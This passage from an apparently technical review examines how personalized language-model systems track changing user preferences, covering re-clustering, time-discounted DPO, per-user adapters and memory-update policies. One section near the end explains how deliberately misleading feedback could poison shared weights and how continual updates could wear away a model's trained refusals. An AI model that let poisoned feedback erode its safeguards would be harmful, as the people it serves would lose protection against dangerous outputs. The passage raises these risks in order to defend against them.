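| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

An answer picked at random from the set won only about 43 percent of the time, so a handful of comparisons helped a lot. The evidence that it mattered how the system chose the pairs is weaker. With standard errors of 3 to 4 points, UserAlign's nine-point lead on food is suggestive, and its lead on images could be chance. UserAlign did somewhat better with participants who played an assigned character instead, reaching 89.2 percent on food and 90.0 percent on images with the larger number of comparisons.

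UserAlign treats each question separately, so outdated records can't distort its results. But the user has to start again every time, and hardly anyone would make five comparisons to get one dinner suggestion. The method also assumes that choices contain no errors. If people chose against their own preference 20 percent of the time, as the earlier estimate from repeated comparisons suggests, all ten choices would match their preferences only 11 percent of the time. People are probably more consistent within a few minutes than across days, and the results with real participants show that the method can tolerate some errors.

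*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) carries over what it learns from each request to the next. It leaves the language model's weights fixed and trains a small reward network that influences the choice of each word. For every request, it writes two answers. One follows the network's current estimate of the user's preferences, and the other favours words whose effect on the user is uncertain. The user picks one, and the network retrains in the background while the old version stays in use.

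Qu and colleagues report that T-POP did better than existing methods and continued to improve with more feedback. GPT-4o simulated the users, each of whom preferred creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. The results therefore show how T-POP learns a fixed preference, which is easier than following one that changes.

T-POP gives every past choice the same weight, so if a user chose longer answers 50 times, it would take 50 choices of shorter answers to cancel them out. Even though T-POP doesn't use groups, it would still need change detection or a way of forgetting old choices.

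### Where re-assignment fails

Re-clustering cannot help if the features don't change when preferences do. For example, P-GRPO's MovieLens groups are based on demographic traits, and rerunning K-means on those traits every night would never detect a new taste in films. The version of FIELDING that uses the least compute and bandwidth has a similar limitation, because it groups clients by how often each category occurs in their data. To detect a change in how inputs relate to categories, FIELDING needs gradients (the direction in which each client's data would push the model's weights), which take more compute and bandwidth.

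Users near the boundary between two groups cause a different problem. Suppose the system measures how much detail people want on a scale from 0 to 1, and two groups have their centres at 0.3 and 0.7. A user's true preference is 0.55 and never changes. Each week the system estimates it from ten new ratings, with the same noise of 0.5 as in the earlier rating example. The estimate falls below the midpoint of 0.5 about 38 percent of the time, so a rule that always picks the nearest group would move her about 24 times a year.

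Either group suits a user at 0.55 about equally well, so the wrong label does her little harm, but an assistant whose style changes every other week would still be annoying. Requiring an estimate below 0.4 to leave the upper group, and above 0.6 to return, halves the number of moves to about 12. But it also delays moves that follow a real change in preference. If a user's preference drops from 0.7 to 0.3, the chance of noticing within a week falls from 90 to 74 percent. Mixing the two groups would avoid the abrupt changes altogether.

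Even with suitable features, there may be too little feedback to assign the user to a group. With one past choice per user, P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8 percent. It rose to 64.6 percent with two choices and 72.7 percent with three, and a fourth made no difference. A system that discards a user's old record after detecting a change has to collect these few choices again, and in the meantime it may serve her worse than it would have with the outdated record.

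Assigning a user to the nearest group also hides cases where no group fits. When home cooks first wanted air fryer recipes, some existing group was still the nearest. UNO's distance limit would catch this, but someone has to set the limit. ClusterRAG puts all outliers into one special group, which is questionable for drift because users who fit no group may not resemble one another. FedDrift gives each such client its own model, but a few comparisons from one language-model user aren't enough to train one. The developer would have to wait for enough similar users and, until then, use the base model or ask a few direct questions.

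Finally, the model may be unable to serve the new group even after the system identifies it. A new label helps if it selects a different adapter, different documents or a different way of scoring answers. P-GRPO's label does none of these after training. P-GenRM can rank candidate answers by the user's new preferences, but this doesn't help if no candidate suits her. T-POP is similarly limited because it chooses among words to which the fixed model already assigns high probability.

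New groups also take time to become useful. FIELDING starts each redrawn group's model as an average of the models its members used before, and Li and colleagues note that this can reduce performance at first. Frequently redrawing groups could keep users in this early stage permanently.

### Letting users correct the label

P-GRPO's developers recommend letting users see and correct their group, which would address several of these problems. A correction needs no statistical test, works for people who rarely rate answers, and shows roughly when the old feedback stopped being valid.

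A small experiment in *P-GenRM* suggests that people's own statements are at least as informative as other descriptions of them. Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model to predict choices from 15 percent of the PRISM data:

| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Demographic details | 63.3% |
| Description inferred by the model | 64.0% |
| The user's written requirements for an AI | 64.2% |
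| Inferred description, written requirements and ratings of what matters to her | 66.2% |

The differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error, so the exact order may not hold. Still, combining what users said with what the model inferred worked best, which supports adding user corrections to automatic re-assignment rather than replacing it.

For this to work, users have to understand what they are correcting. They can't interpret a K-means centre, which is a list of numbers, or a label like "group 17". P-GenRM's written descriptions would be easier to check. A user could read that she likes concrete recommendations and dislikes overconfident claims, and cross out whatever no longer applies. Few people will look for these descriptions on their own, so when the system's own test is undecided, it could show the user the relevant sentence and ask whether it is still true.

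## Experiments on continually updating model weights

If no existing model or adapter suits what users now want, re-clustering isn't enough and the developer has to train again. The old feedback is hard to use for this because some of it is out of date, and the developer can rarely tell from the data which parts.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

The simplest approach is to train on all the feedback but count the older part less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, build this into DPO, which trains directly on people's choices. Their version, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), needs one extra piece of information, the time $t_i$ of each choice. If $T$ is the present, training minimizes

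$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\,\text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{ref}(y_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i')}{\pi_{ref}(y_i')}\right)$$

$y_i$ is the answer the person preferred, and $y_i'$ is the one she rejected. The sigmoid function turns the gap between their implicit rewards into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Everything after $\gamma$ is ordinary DPO, so the two methods are the same when $\gamma=1$.

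With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.95, a comparison from the latest step counts in full, one from about 13.5 steps earlier counts half, and one from 99 steps earlier counts 0.6 percent. If preferences have not changed, this weighting loses roughly three-fifths of the information in 100 steps of comparisons, because the weighted average is about as noisy as an equal average over 39 steps.

The same discount would make P-GRPO's running mean of rewards adapt faster. In the earlier example of a group that shifted as a whole, the mean took 30,000 new rewards to fall below 0.5. With a discount of 0.95 per step, it would fall below 0.5 in 28 steps, however long the old record was.

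Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the trained model loses compared with the best model for today's preferences. For a simplified model whose rewards are weighted sums of $d$ features, the limit is at most of the order

$$\frac{d\sqrt{B}}{n^{1/4}}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $B$ is the total distance that the true preferences may have moved. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard results for fixed preferences need only four times as many. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate, $B$ grows along with the data and the limit stops shrinking. The proof also sets the discount from $B$, so the developer has to know in advance how much drift to expect.

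### Simulated drift in Llama 2

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, using comparisons spread over 100 time steps. They then measured how often the model's implicit reward picked the preferred answer at step 101, where guessing would score 50 percent. No real person changed her mind in these data. The researchers created the drift by changing where the labels came from:

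- In one dataset, one reward model labelled the answers up to step 50, 65 or 80, and a different reward model labelled the rest.
- In another, the preferences came from surveys. They matched American opinion for the first third of the steps, shifted gradually, and matched German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion for the last third.
- The third dataset moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, suddenly in some runs and gradually in others.

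NS-DPO's lead over DPO was largest, up to about 20 percentage points, when the switch came late and the two sources of labels disagreed on most of the comparisons. This is because only 20 percent of the comparisons reflect the new preferences after a switch at step 81, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. A discount of 0.95 gives those 20 percent about 65 percent of the total weight. The two methods did about equally well when the sources disagreed on 70 percent of the comparisons or fewer, and when there was no drift.

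With gradual drift, NS-DPO scored above 60 percent on the survey data, compared with about 55 percent for DPO, and led by more than ten points on the shift from helpfulness to safety. Adding the time step to the prompt as text made no meaningful difference. (As printed, the formula for the gradual shift runs backwards in the middle third, from safety to helpfulness, which is presumably a misprint.)

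In the experiments with a sudden shift from helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers set the discount using the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know. For a switch at step 81, their rule gives a discount of about 0.76, which halves a comparison's weight every 2.5 steps. The discount may not have to be exact, though. In a simpler simulation without a language model, accuracy stayed above 80 percent for discounts from 0.5 to 0.97.

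Picking the preferred answer from a pair is also easier than writing it. A model can learn to rank short answers above long ones and still write long ones, and these scores wouldn't show that.

NS-DPO tracks preference changes across a population rather than for each user, because it records when each choice was made but not who made it. It produces one model for everyone, so the model still favors whatever most users currently prefer. It also discounts old feedback at the same rate for everyone, including people whose preferences haven't changed. A developer could apply NS-DPO separately to each preference group, which would suit the students who all switched from full solutions to hints. But it wouldn't detect that one of those students now belongs in another group.

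The closest later method seems to be *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025), which also adds time-dependent weights to DPO. But its weights depend on the turn within a conversation, so it addresses changing context more than lasting changes in a person.

### Updating one adapter per user

SPRInG, Kim and Kim's system, does follow individual users. They tested it on the abstracts and reviews whose changes over five periods they had already measured. Each person gets a separate adapter on top of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. The first period provides the initial training data. In each later period, the system updates the adapter on the earliest 90 percent of the texts, then generates versions of the remaining 10 percent from prompts such as a paper's title. The score is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the person wrote.

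Kim and Kim compared SPRInG with several established ways of updating:

- OPPU trains an ordinary adapter for each user. One version uses only the current period's texts. The other keeps training the same adapter on all the texts so far.
- Replay mixes stored older texts with the new ones. CAMA selects new texts that the model predicts with above-average confidence, while SAR favours older texts that are unlike the others or that training has rarely used.
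- A weight penalty discourages changes to weights that mattered earlier. EWC-LoRA estimates the importance $F_i$ of each adapter weight $\phi_i$ and adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_i F_i(\phi_i-\phi_i^{\text{old}})^2$.
- Orthogonal updates, as in O-LoRA, restrict new changes to directions at right angles to earlier ones, so that new learning interferes less with old.

| Method | Abstracts, period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Abstracts, average | Reviews, average |
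|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.300 | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| OPPU, current period only | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.318 | 0.319 | 0.307 |
| OPPU, all texts so far | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.292 | 0.282 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| CAMA (replay) | 0.336 | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.312 |
| SAR (replay) | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.326 | 0.312 |
| EWC-LoRA (weight penalty) | 0.337 | 0.335 | 0.328 | 0.323 | 0.331 | 0.312 |
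| O-LoRA (orthogonal updates) | 0.334 | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.299 | 0.309 | 0.304 |
| SPRInG | 0.346 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.350 | 0.326 |

The adapter that kept training on all texts got steadily worse at writing abstracts, with its score falling from 0.319 to 0.282. By the third period, it did worse than the unadapted model. On reviews, the same procedure still did slightly better than the unadapted model at the end, scoring 0.306 compared with 0.303.

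Overfitting is a more likely cause of the decline than catastrophic forgetting, which doesn't fit the experiment because the adapter was trained on the old texts again at every update and tested on new ones. With two passes through the data per update, the paper's standard setting, the adapter had been trained on the texts from the first period ten times by the end. None of the scores in the table measures forgetting directly, because Kim and Kim report each method's score on the current period, not its later score on earlier periods.

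When a user's preferences drift, the model should forget some of what it learned. Researchers designed replay, weight penalties and orthogonal updates for models that learn a series of separate tasks, where learning French, for example, shouldn't make the model worse at German. If a user who used to like long answers now likes short ones, replaying her old choices teaches the model to write long answers again. A weight penalty makes it harder to change the weights that control length, and orthogonal updates make it harder to reverse what those weights learned. This could be why O-LoRA's performance fell to that of the unadapted model after a single further update, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

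### What SPRInG learns from

SPRInG trains on only 30 percent of each period's texts, those with the highest drift score. The score compares how probable a text is according to the unadapted model and according to the user's current adapter:

$$S=\left(\log p_{\text{base}}-\log p_{\text{adapted}}\right)+\log p_{\text{base}}$$

Both logarithms are averages per token. The part in brackets measures novelty and is high when the adapter predicts the text worse than the unadapted model does. The last term is meant to filter out garbled text, to which every model assigns low probability.

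| Text (invented examples) | $\log p_{\text{base}}$ | $\log p_{\text{adapted}}$ | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New style, common among other writers | −2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| The user's familiar style | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| New style, rare among other writers | −4.0 | −4.6 | −3.4 |
| Garbled text | −6.0 | −6.2 | −5.8 |

The score works as intended for the first, second and fourth texts. But it ranks a new and unusual style below the user's familiar one, even though the unusual style has the largest novelty term. A user who adopts an unusual style may therefore wait longer for her adapter to reflect it.

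The results don't show whether the selection helps by detecting drift or by favoring clean, predictable texts. On abstracts, adapters trained on the 30 percent of texts with the highest drift scores averaged 0.324, compared with 0.312 for a random 30 percent and 0.284 for the lowest 30 percent. On reviews, all three scores were between 0.309 and 0.313. When Kim and Kim removed the novelty term and ranked texts only by their probability under the unadapted model, the score on abstracts was almost the same, at 0.323. Drift scores on abstracts also tended to be higher for texts the adapter already predicted well, with a rank correlation of about 0.70.

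SPRInG's selection also does little better than the simplest alternative. An ordinary adapter trained only on the current period averaged 0.319 on abstracts, so selective updating added only 0.005. Kim and Kim report a larger gain, 8 percent over training on everything. But their scores for training on everything match those of the declining OPPU adapter to the third decimal, so the comparison probably uses the run that repeated its old texts.

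### How much comes from retrieval

After each update, SPRInG scores the selected texts again and stores up to 50 that the adapter still predicts poorly. Kim and Kim call this store a replay buffer, but SPRInG never trains on it. For each new request, SPRInG searches the buffer for two texts that resemble it. If they are similar enough, the adapted model predicts each next token twice, once with the retrieved texts in its prompt and once without, and SPRInG averages the two sets of probabilities. If the model gives a word a 60 percent chance with the retrieved texts and 20 percent without them, its final probability is 40 percent.

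| What the system uses | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| Updated adapter | 0.324 | 0.313 |
| Updated adapter and retrieved texts | 0.351 | 0.319 |
| The same, but only with sufficiently similar texts | 0.350 | 0.326 |

The adapter accounts for slightly less than half of SPRInG's gain over the unadapted model, and retrieval for the rest. On abstracts, the adapter alone scored below CAMA's 0.337, so SPRInG's lead there came entirely from retrieval, which CAMA did not have. Kim and Kim didn't test CAMA with the same retrieval, but it might well have come first if they had.

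Mixing the two predictions seems to matter more than retrieval. Without mixing, and with the retrieved texts always in its prompt, the adapted model scored 0.294 on abstracts and 0.276 on reviews, below the unadapted model on both.

SPRInG's lead over CAMA is small but probably real. Resampling the test cases gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.016 for the difference on abstracts, but this doesn't account for chance variation in training. Over three training runs with 20 users, CAMA's score had a standard deviation of 0.014, about as large as the lead. A language model used as a judge also preferred SPRInG's abstracts to CAMA's in 64 percent of comparisons and its reviews in 84 percent, counting only comparisons where the verdict was clear and didn't depend on the order of the texts.

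Results with other base models are less favourable to updating weights. The unadapted Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, scored 0.358 on a subset of the abstracts. The ordinary adapter for the current period lowered this to 0.351, and CAMA to 0.331. SPRInG reached 0.398, but its adapter has no separate score, so we can't tell whether updating the weights helped or hurt.

When a user's preference really changes, SPRInG may go on retrieving examples of the old one. As the adapter learns the new style, it predicts texts in the old style less well, which raises their scores and makes the system more likely to keep them in the store. The store does not use dates, and a rule that removed old texts, or gave them less weight as NS-DPO does, would reduce this risk.

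### Sudden changes and noisier data

To simulate a sudden change, Kim and Kim replaced the third and fourth periods of one author's record with another author's texts, then returned to the first author. SPRInG scored at most 0.007 lower than it did on the unbroken record. They conclude that SPRInG is robust to abrupt shifts.

The drop is surprisingly small for a complete change of author. By each test, the adapter had already trained on probably 30 to 70 of the new author's texts from the same period, so it may have learned quickly. Or most of what it learns may be how scientific abstracts generally sound, whoever writes them. Testing an adapter trained on other people's abstracts would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include this test.

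Another test used raw Amazon reviews of books, music and films, with 20 users in each category. SPRInG scored between 0.313 and 0.327. The best alternative, the ordinary adapter for the current period, scored between 0.296 and 0.306, and CAMA scored below the unadapted model in all three categories. These data are noisier than the main benchmark but contain no deliberately added false or fleeting preferences, so the test doesn't measure how well SPRInG ignores them.

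### Ten preference changes in a row

SPRInG's users each had hundreds of texts and changed at their own pace. *PrefMoE* (Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer, 2026) instead changed the preferences of selected users and then updated a model the users shared. Its models answer questions about pictures for a particular user, such as which of four outfits she would choose. The dataset has 50 users with preferences in entertainment, fashion, lifestyle, shopping and travel.

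PrefMoE's main purpose is to stop the model from answering with whatever is most popular. It represents a user's preferences in each area as a part shared by everybody plus a personal deviation:

$$z_{i,f}=\bar z_f+\Delta_{i,f}$$

where $i$ is the user and $f$ the area. Each area has its own adapter, and a small routing network decides from the picture and the question how much each adapter should contribute. With LLaVA-1.5-7B as the base model and no changes in preferences, PrefMoE answered 67.3 percent of preference questions correctly, compared with 44.1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

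To test repeated updating, Lyu and colleagues divided the users into ten groups. At each of ten steps, one group's preferences changed, and the update used only that group's new data. They compared PrefMoE with TG-LLaVA, an earlier image-and-text model.

| Model | Accuracy at the start | After ten updates | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TG-LLaVA | 54.1% | 49.6% | 4.6 points |
| PrefMoE | 67.5% | 60.7% | 6.9 points |

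PrefMoE was right more often than TG-LLaVA at every stage where Lyu and colleagues report a score, although its accuracy fell more. Users are affected by how often the model is right, so the smaller fall doesn't make TG-LLaVA the better choice. A small fall can mean that a model had little accuracy to lose, and a model that guessed at random before and after the updates would show no fall.

PrefMoE finished with a higher score than TG-LLaVA but lost more of its initial accuracy, about 10 percent compared with 8 percent, and its lead shrank from 13.4 to 11.1 points. In a shorter test, with two rounds that each changed 30 percent of the users, PrefMoE also fell slightly more, by 4.4 points compared with 4.1. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that PrefMoE resists forgetting better.

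The fall in accuracy has more than one possible cause. The model may never have properly learned a group's new preferences, or later updates for other groups may have overwritten them. The reported scores for each group begin with its own update, so they don't cover users who were still waiting for theirs. Scores for those users would help show whether the updates harmed people whose preferences had not changed. The figures labeled preference accuracy also seem to cover more than preferences, because their starting values match the overall scores in the paper's main results, which include questions about recognizing people and objects.

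Changes in users' profiles (the descriptions of who they are) lowered accuracy more than changes in their preferences did. After two rounds of profile changes, PrefMoE's overall accuracy had fallen by 6.3 points and TG-LLaVA's by 5.4.

### What updating costs

Storing an adapter for each user takes little space. SPRInG's adapter takes up 6.2 megabytes per user in a common compressed format, and its stored texts take up another 0.3, so a million users would need about 6.5 terabytes. Kim and Kim suggest that users who change in similar ways could share adapters, which would save space but bring back the problem of outdated group labels.

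SPRInG took about 1.6 times as long per token as the unadapted model when answering, because it makes two predictions for each token whenever it uses retrieved texts. A variant that makes the second prediction only when the first is uncertain took 1.11 to 1.15 times as long and kept between half and four-fifths of the gain in ROUGE-1.

The amount of compute needed for training is harder to judge. SPRInG trains on less than a third of the new texts, but it first has to run both the unadapted and the adapted model on all of them, and Kim and Kim don't report how long an update takes. A full PrefMoE training run takes 8 to 16 GPU-hours with the 7-billion-parameter model and 450 to 600 with a 72-billion-parameter one. Retraining the larger model from scratch after each of ten preference changes would take 4,500 to 6,000 GPU-hours. Updating only on new data avoids most of this computation but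 leads to the losses in the table above.

Every update produces a different model, which the developer should test again. Running PrefMoE's 2,145 test questions takes 1 to 2 GPU-hours for the small model and 40 to 80 for the large one. If each of a million users had their own adapter, testing every adapter on 100 prompts after each weekly update would mean generating 100 million answers a week.

Adapters can make a model much worse, so skipping these tests is risky. When Kim and Kim doubled the ordinary adapter's rank (a measure of its size) from 8 to 16, its score on abstracts fell from 0.318 to 0.245, far below the unadapted model's 0.30. A developer could set aside some of each user's recent choices and keep the old adapter unless the new one predicts them better. With only ten choices, however, the margin of error on either adapter's accuracy is about 30 percentage points, so this check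 would detect only very large drops in accuracy.

### Moods, manipulation and lost safeguards

An updating system can also learn a temporary need as if it were a lasting preference. A user who wants one-line answers because his train is leaving gives the same feedback as one whose taste has changed. SPRInG would be slow to distinguish the two because it always trains on the highest-scoring 30 percent of a period's texts, even if the user has not changed. Those texts may include some from an unusual evening.

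NS-DPO has a similar weakness when the discount is strong. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a long record, the latest step has about 5 percent of the total weight, so one unusual week in a weekly schedule does little harm. With the factor of 0.76 used for the late switch to safety, the latest step has 24 percent. Running change detection before each update would reduce the problem but would also delay the response to real changes.

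Kim and Kim mention preference poisoning, or deliberately misleading feedback, as a risk of continual personalization, but they don't test it. If each user has a separate adapter, most of the damage stays with the account that supplied the feedback. If users share weights, the damage reaches everyone, and discounting older feedback makes it easier to cause. Over 100 steps with equal amounts of feedback, a false rating in the latest step has about five times as much influence with a discount of 0.95 as without one, although its influence also fades faster. Developers can limit how much any one account contributes to an update, or hold sudden bursts of similar feedback for review. Holding feedback for review would also delay updates when many users' preferences really do change together.

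Models learn to refuse dangerous requests in training, so later training can weaken that behavior. A user's feedback might even contribute to this, since people rarely reward a refusal. The experiments with NS-DPO, SPRInG and PrefMoE measured ranking accuracy, word overlap and correct answers about pictures, and a loss of safeguards could go unnoticed in all three. In NS-DPO's tests, preferences shifted from helpfulness to safety, but the method would follow a shift in the opposite direction just as readily.

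*Value Drifts* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. It traced the stances that models express on various topics through successive stages of training, and found that DPO and two other preference-training methods barely changed them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study measured stances on topics rather than refusals of dangerous requests, and its preference data came from two standard datasets rather than a stream of one user's approvals. The models had also acquired those stances during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. SPRInG's updates are supervised fine-tuning, so the finding about preference training doesn't suggest that they are safe.

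Developers can add examples of proper refusals to every update and repeat the same safety tests afterwards. Replay is better suited to maintaining refusals than preferences, because examples of refusals don't become outdated when a user's tastes change.

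## Experiments on updating a user's memory while the weights stay fixed

Instead of retraining a model when a user changes, a developer can change the information the model receives about her. This user memory sits outside the model, so updating it requires no training and can't cause catastrophic forgetting. A wrong entry affects only one user, and the developer can undo it if the old version still exists. User memory comes in three main forms:

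- Text notes are short statements such as "prefers long explanations", usually written by a language model. Users can read and correct them.
- Retrieved conversations need no rewriting, but old wishes stay in the archive next to new ones.
- User vectors are lists of numbers computed from behaviour. They are compact and easy to recompute, but nobody can read them.

### Combining recent and long-run evidence

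Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, present PAMU, which adds a description of the user's preferred style to each prompt. After every turn, it scores the conversation on tone, emotion, answer length, density of information and formality. It then averages each score $p_t$ in two ways and combines the results:

$$\text{SW}_t=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t}p_i,\qquad \text{EMA}_t=\beta\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,p_t$$

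$$\hat w_t=\lambda\,\text{SW}_t+(1-\lambda)\,\text{EMA}_t$$

The sliding-window average (SW) covers only the last $W$ turns. The exponential moving average (EMA) covers the whole history but gives older turns less weight. PAMU turns the combined score into words, such as "brief" for a length score below 0.33.

Suppose a user's length score has long been 0.8, then drops to 0.2 and stays there. With invented settings of a five-turn window, $\beta=0.9$ and equal weights, the combined score is still 0.71 after one turn, 0.38 after five and just below 0.33 after eight.

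PAMU declares a change when the two averages are far enough apart relative to their variability:

$$C_t=\frac{|\text{SW}_t-\text{EMA}_t|}{\epsilon+\sqrt{\text{Var}(\text{SW})+\text{Var}(\text{EMA})}}>\delta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Sun and colleagues do not give a value for the threshold $\delta$. In the example, the averages are 0.35 apart five turns after the sudden drop. If the same drop were spread over 100 turns, the averages would be only about 0.04 apart, so the test could easily miss it. The style description might adapt anyway, because the printed algorithm rewrites it every turn, whether or not PAMU has detected a change.

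A more serious problem is that PAMU estimates a user's preferred answer length from the length of the model's own answers. If a user now wants short answers but keeps getting long ones, PAMU still records a preference for long ones.

### What PAMU's results measure

The abstract mentions five memory systems, but the paper names and reports results for only four. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B on questions about when things happened. The scores are averages of F1 and BLEU-1, two measures of word overlap with a reference answer. In the middle column, PAMU kept using the preferences it had estimated from the first five turns.

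| Memory system | Without PAMU | Preferences never updated | Full PAMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReadAgent | 11.7 | 12.3 | 15.6 |
| MemoryBank | 13.3 | 16.2 | 18.5 |
| MemGPT | 9.7 | 13.2 | 16.6 |
| A-Mem | 16.1 | 19.5 | 22.4 |

In three of the four systems, slightly more than half the gain remained without any updating. On questions answerable from a single session, BLEU-1 rose clearly but F1 hardly changed. With A-Mem and a small Qwen model, for example, BLEU-1 rose from 11.35 to 15.73, while F1 rose only from 17.24 to 17.93. PAMU may therefore have changed the wording of answers more than their correctness.

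These questions come from LoCoMo, a set of 50 long dialogues, and ask about facts mentioned in one session, facts spread over several sessions, and the timing of events. The answers, such as the date of someone's holiday, don't depend on the user's preferences, so the questions don't test changed preferences.

The only preference change in the paper occurs in one scripted five-turn dialogue. The user first wants something short and funny, then says she has a serious task and asks for a detailed explanation of quantum computing. Ten human judges rated the fit of the answer at 4.5 out of 5 with PAMU and 2.2 without it. But this is a change of task, and the user might want short, funny answers again once the task is done.

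### A user vector as a single token

Huber, Fazelnia and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding-to-Prefix*, describe a method developed at Spotify. A separate system, such as a music recommender, computes a vector $c$ from the user's behaviour. A small network converts it into

$$p=\text{LayerNorm}(\text{ReLU}(W_1c))\,W_2+b$$

The language model receives $p$ in front of the prompt as a "soft" token, which doesn't correspond to any word. Training adjusts only the small network, and the language model stays fixed. When the user's behaviour changes, the recommender computes a new $c$, and the next request uses it without further training.

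The user vectors in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) are harder to refresh. The system learns a vector for each user during training, so changing that vector requires more training.

Huber and colleagues tested their method with LLaMA-3.2-3B on four tasks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the actual reply, so lower is better. The podcast score is how often the right episode appeared among 30 suggestions.

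| Information about the user | Dialogue (perplexity) | Headlines (ROUGE-L) | Music (predicted engagement) | Podcasts (hit rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.40 | 14.66 | baseline | baseline |
| A random user's vector | 26.56 | 14.79 | +5.0% | +0.7% |
| Her own vector | 24.67 | 16.75 | +12.9% | +2.2% |
| Text description | 30.00 | not reported | not reported | +10.3% |
| Her own vector and text | not reported | not reported | not reported | +13.7% |

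In dialogue, a random vector achieved about 90 percent of the improvement, so most of the gain came from having a trained token rather than from personalization. For headlines, only the user's own vector helped. For podcasts, a text description worked much better than the vector, and the two together worked best.

A random vector was also never much worse than no vector, which suggests that an outdated vector would mostly remove the benefit of personalization without doing further harm. In contrast, documents from a random user lowered ClusterRAG's scores considerably.

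None of these experiments tested drift. The dialogue and headline vectors never changed. The music and podcast vectors did change, but Huber and colleagues did not compare them with older vectors for the same users, so their claim that the method is "likely" to be more robust to gradual drift is untested. A NeurIPS abstract for *Embedding-to-Prefix* describes the method as continual personalization, but it reports the same 12.9 percent gain and no test of outdated vectors.

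The method also requires access to the language model's internals, which many commercial services don't offer. If the vectors as a whole shift substantially, the small network needs retraining too.

### Long explanations in March, short ones in June

When a user's memory is stored as text notes, the developer has to decide what happens to an old preference when a new one arrives. Suppose a user asks for long explanations in March and short ones in June, then asks in July how mortgage interest works.

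| Policy | What the model receives in July | If June was only a busy month |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | "Prefers short explanations." | The answer is too short, and nothing in the notes shows that she ever liked long ones. |
| Add dates | "March: prefers long explanations. June: prefers short explanations." | The model probably follows the newer note and answers too briefly, but the March note survives. |
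| Keep both, unmarked | "Prefers long explanations. Prefers short explanations." | The model may pick either, and may pick differently next time. |

If her preference has really changed, the first two policies work and the third is unreliable. If it hasn't, none of them reliably gives her the long explanation she wants. The notes omit the reason for her June request, which would have been the most useful information. "Short explanations while work is busy" would have been a better note, but the system could have written it only if she had mentioned her workload or it had asked her.

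In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use notes that each contain a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether it is active, replaced or withdrawn. A note can therefore record that an order of oat milk applied to only one delivery. They trained a model to write new notes from the conversation history for each request, so a mistaken note need not persist.

The extra fields helped only slightly. With two language models, the full notes raised accuracy over plain ones by 1.3 and 1.9 points on PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark that includes changing preferences. Lu and colleagues break down the main scores by type of task, so those scores don't show how much the fields helped when preferences had changed.

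Systems can also combine policies. In an example from *Agentic Memory* (2026), a user changes her preferred study session from 60 to 120 minutes. The system overwrites the note but adds that the old value was 60. After she confirms that 120 minutes suits her, it deletes that note and writes a new one without the old value. Waiting for confirmation prevents some mistakes, but a user might well confirm a temporary preference, such as wanting short answers during a busy June.

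### Comparing the policies

Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, provide the closest comparison, although they tested changed facts, not preferences. Their method decides on the current value when new information arrives and keeps the old value, marked as replaced. In one test, an object moved one to eight times, and a small language model had to say where it was now.

| Number of moves | All reports kept, unmarked | All reports numbered in order | Current value recorded, old ones marked |
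|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 97.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 80.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 64.3% | 100% |

After several moves, order numbers helped a lot, but the model still made mistakes when it had to work out the latest position itself. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes.

In another test, a stream of facts replaced earlier ones without being flagged as updates. With the shortest stream, a store of unmarked facts led to the outdated answer 37.5 percent of the time. Order numbers reduced this to 6.3 percent and Qin and Lu's method to 4.7 percent, so order numbers achieved nearly all of the benefit. Mem0, which can overwrite or delete notes, gave the outdated answer 43.8 percent of the time. This is weak evidence against overwriting, because Mem0's main problem was that it failed to overwrite, carrying out only 8.6 percent of the replacements.

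Keeping the old value matters most when an update turns out to be wrong. Qin and Lu added a false update and later withdrew it without repeating the original value. Their system restored the original every time, while a version that deleted old values never did. The busy user is a harder case, since people rarely say that an old request no longer applies. She might start asking follow-up questions in July because the short answers leave too much out.

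In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested changed preferences in a simulation without a language model. The TEPA method archives a preference once enough recent evidence contradicts it, and tests a replacement on a few tasks before using it. After preferences reversed, it succeeded 87.2 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent with no memory and 13.8 percent with a memory that kept every note active.

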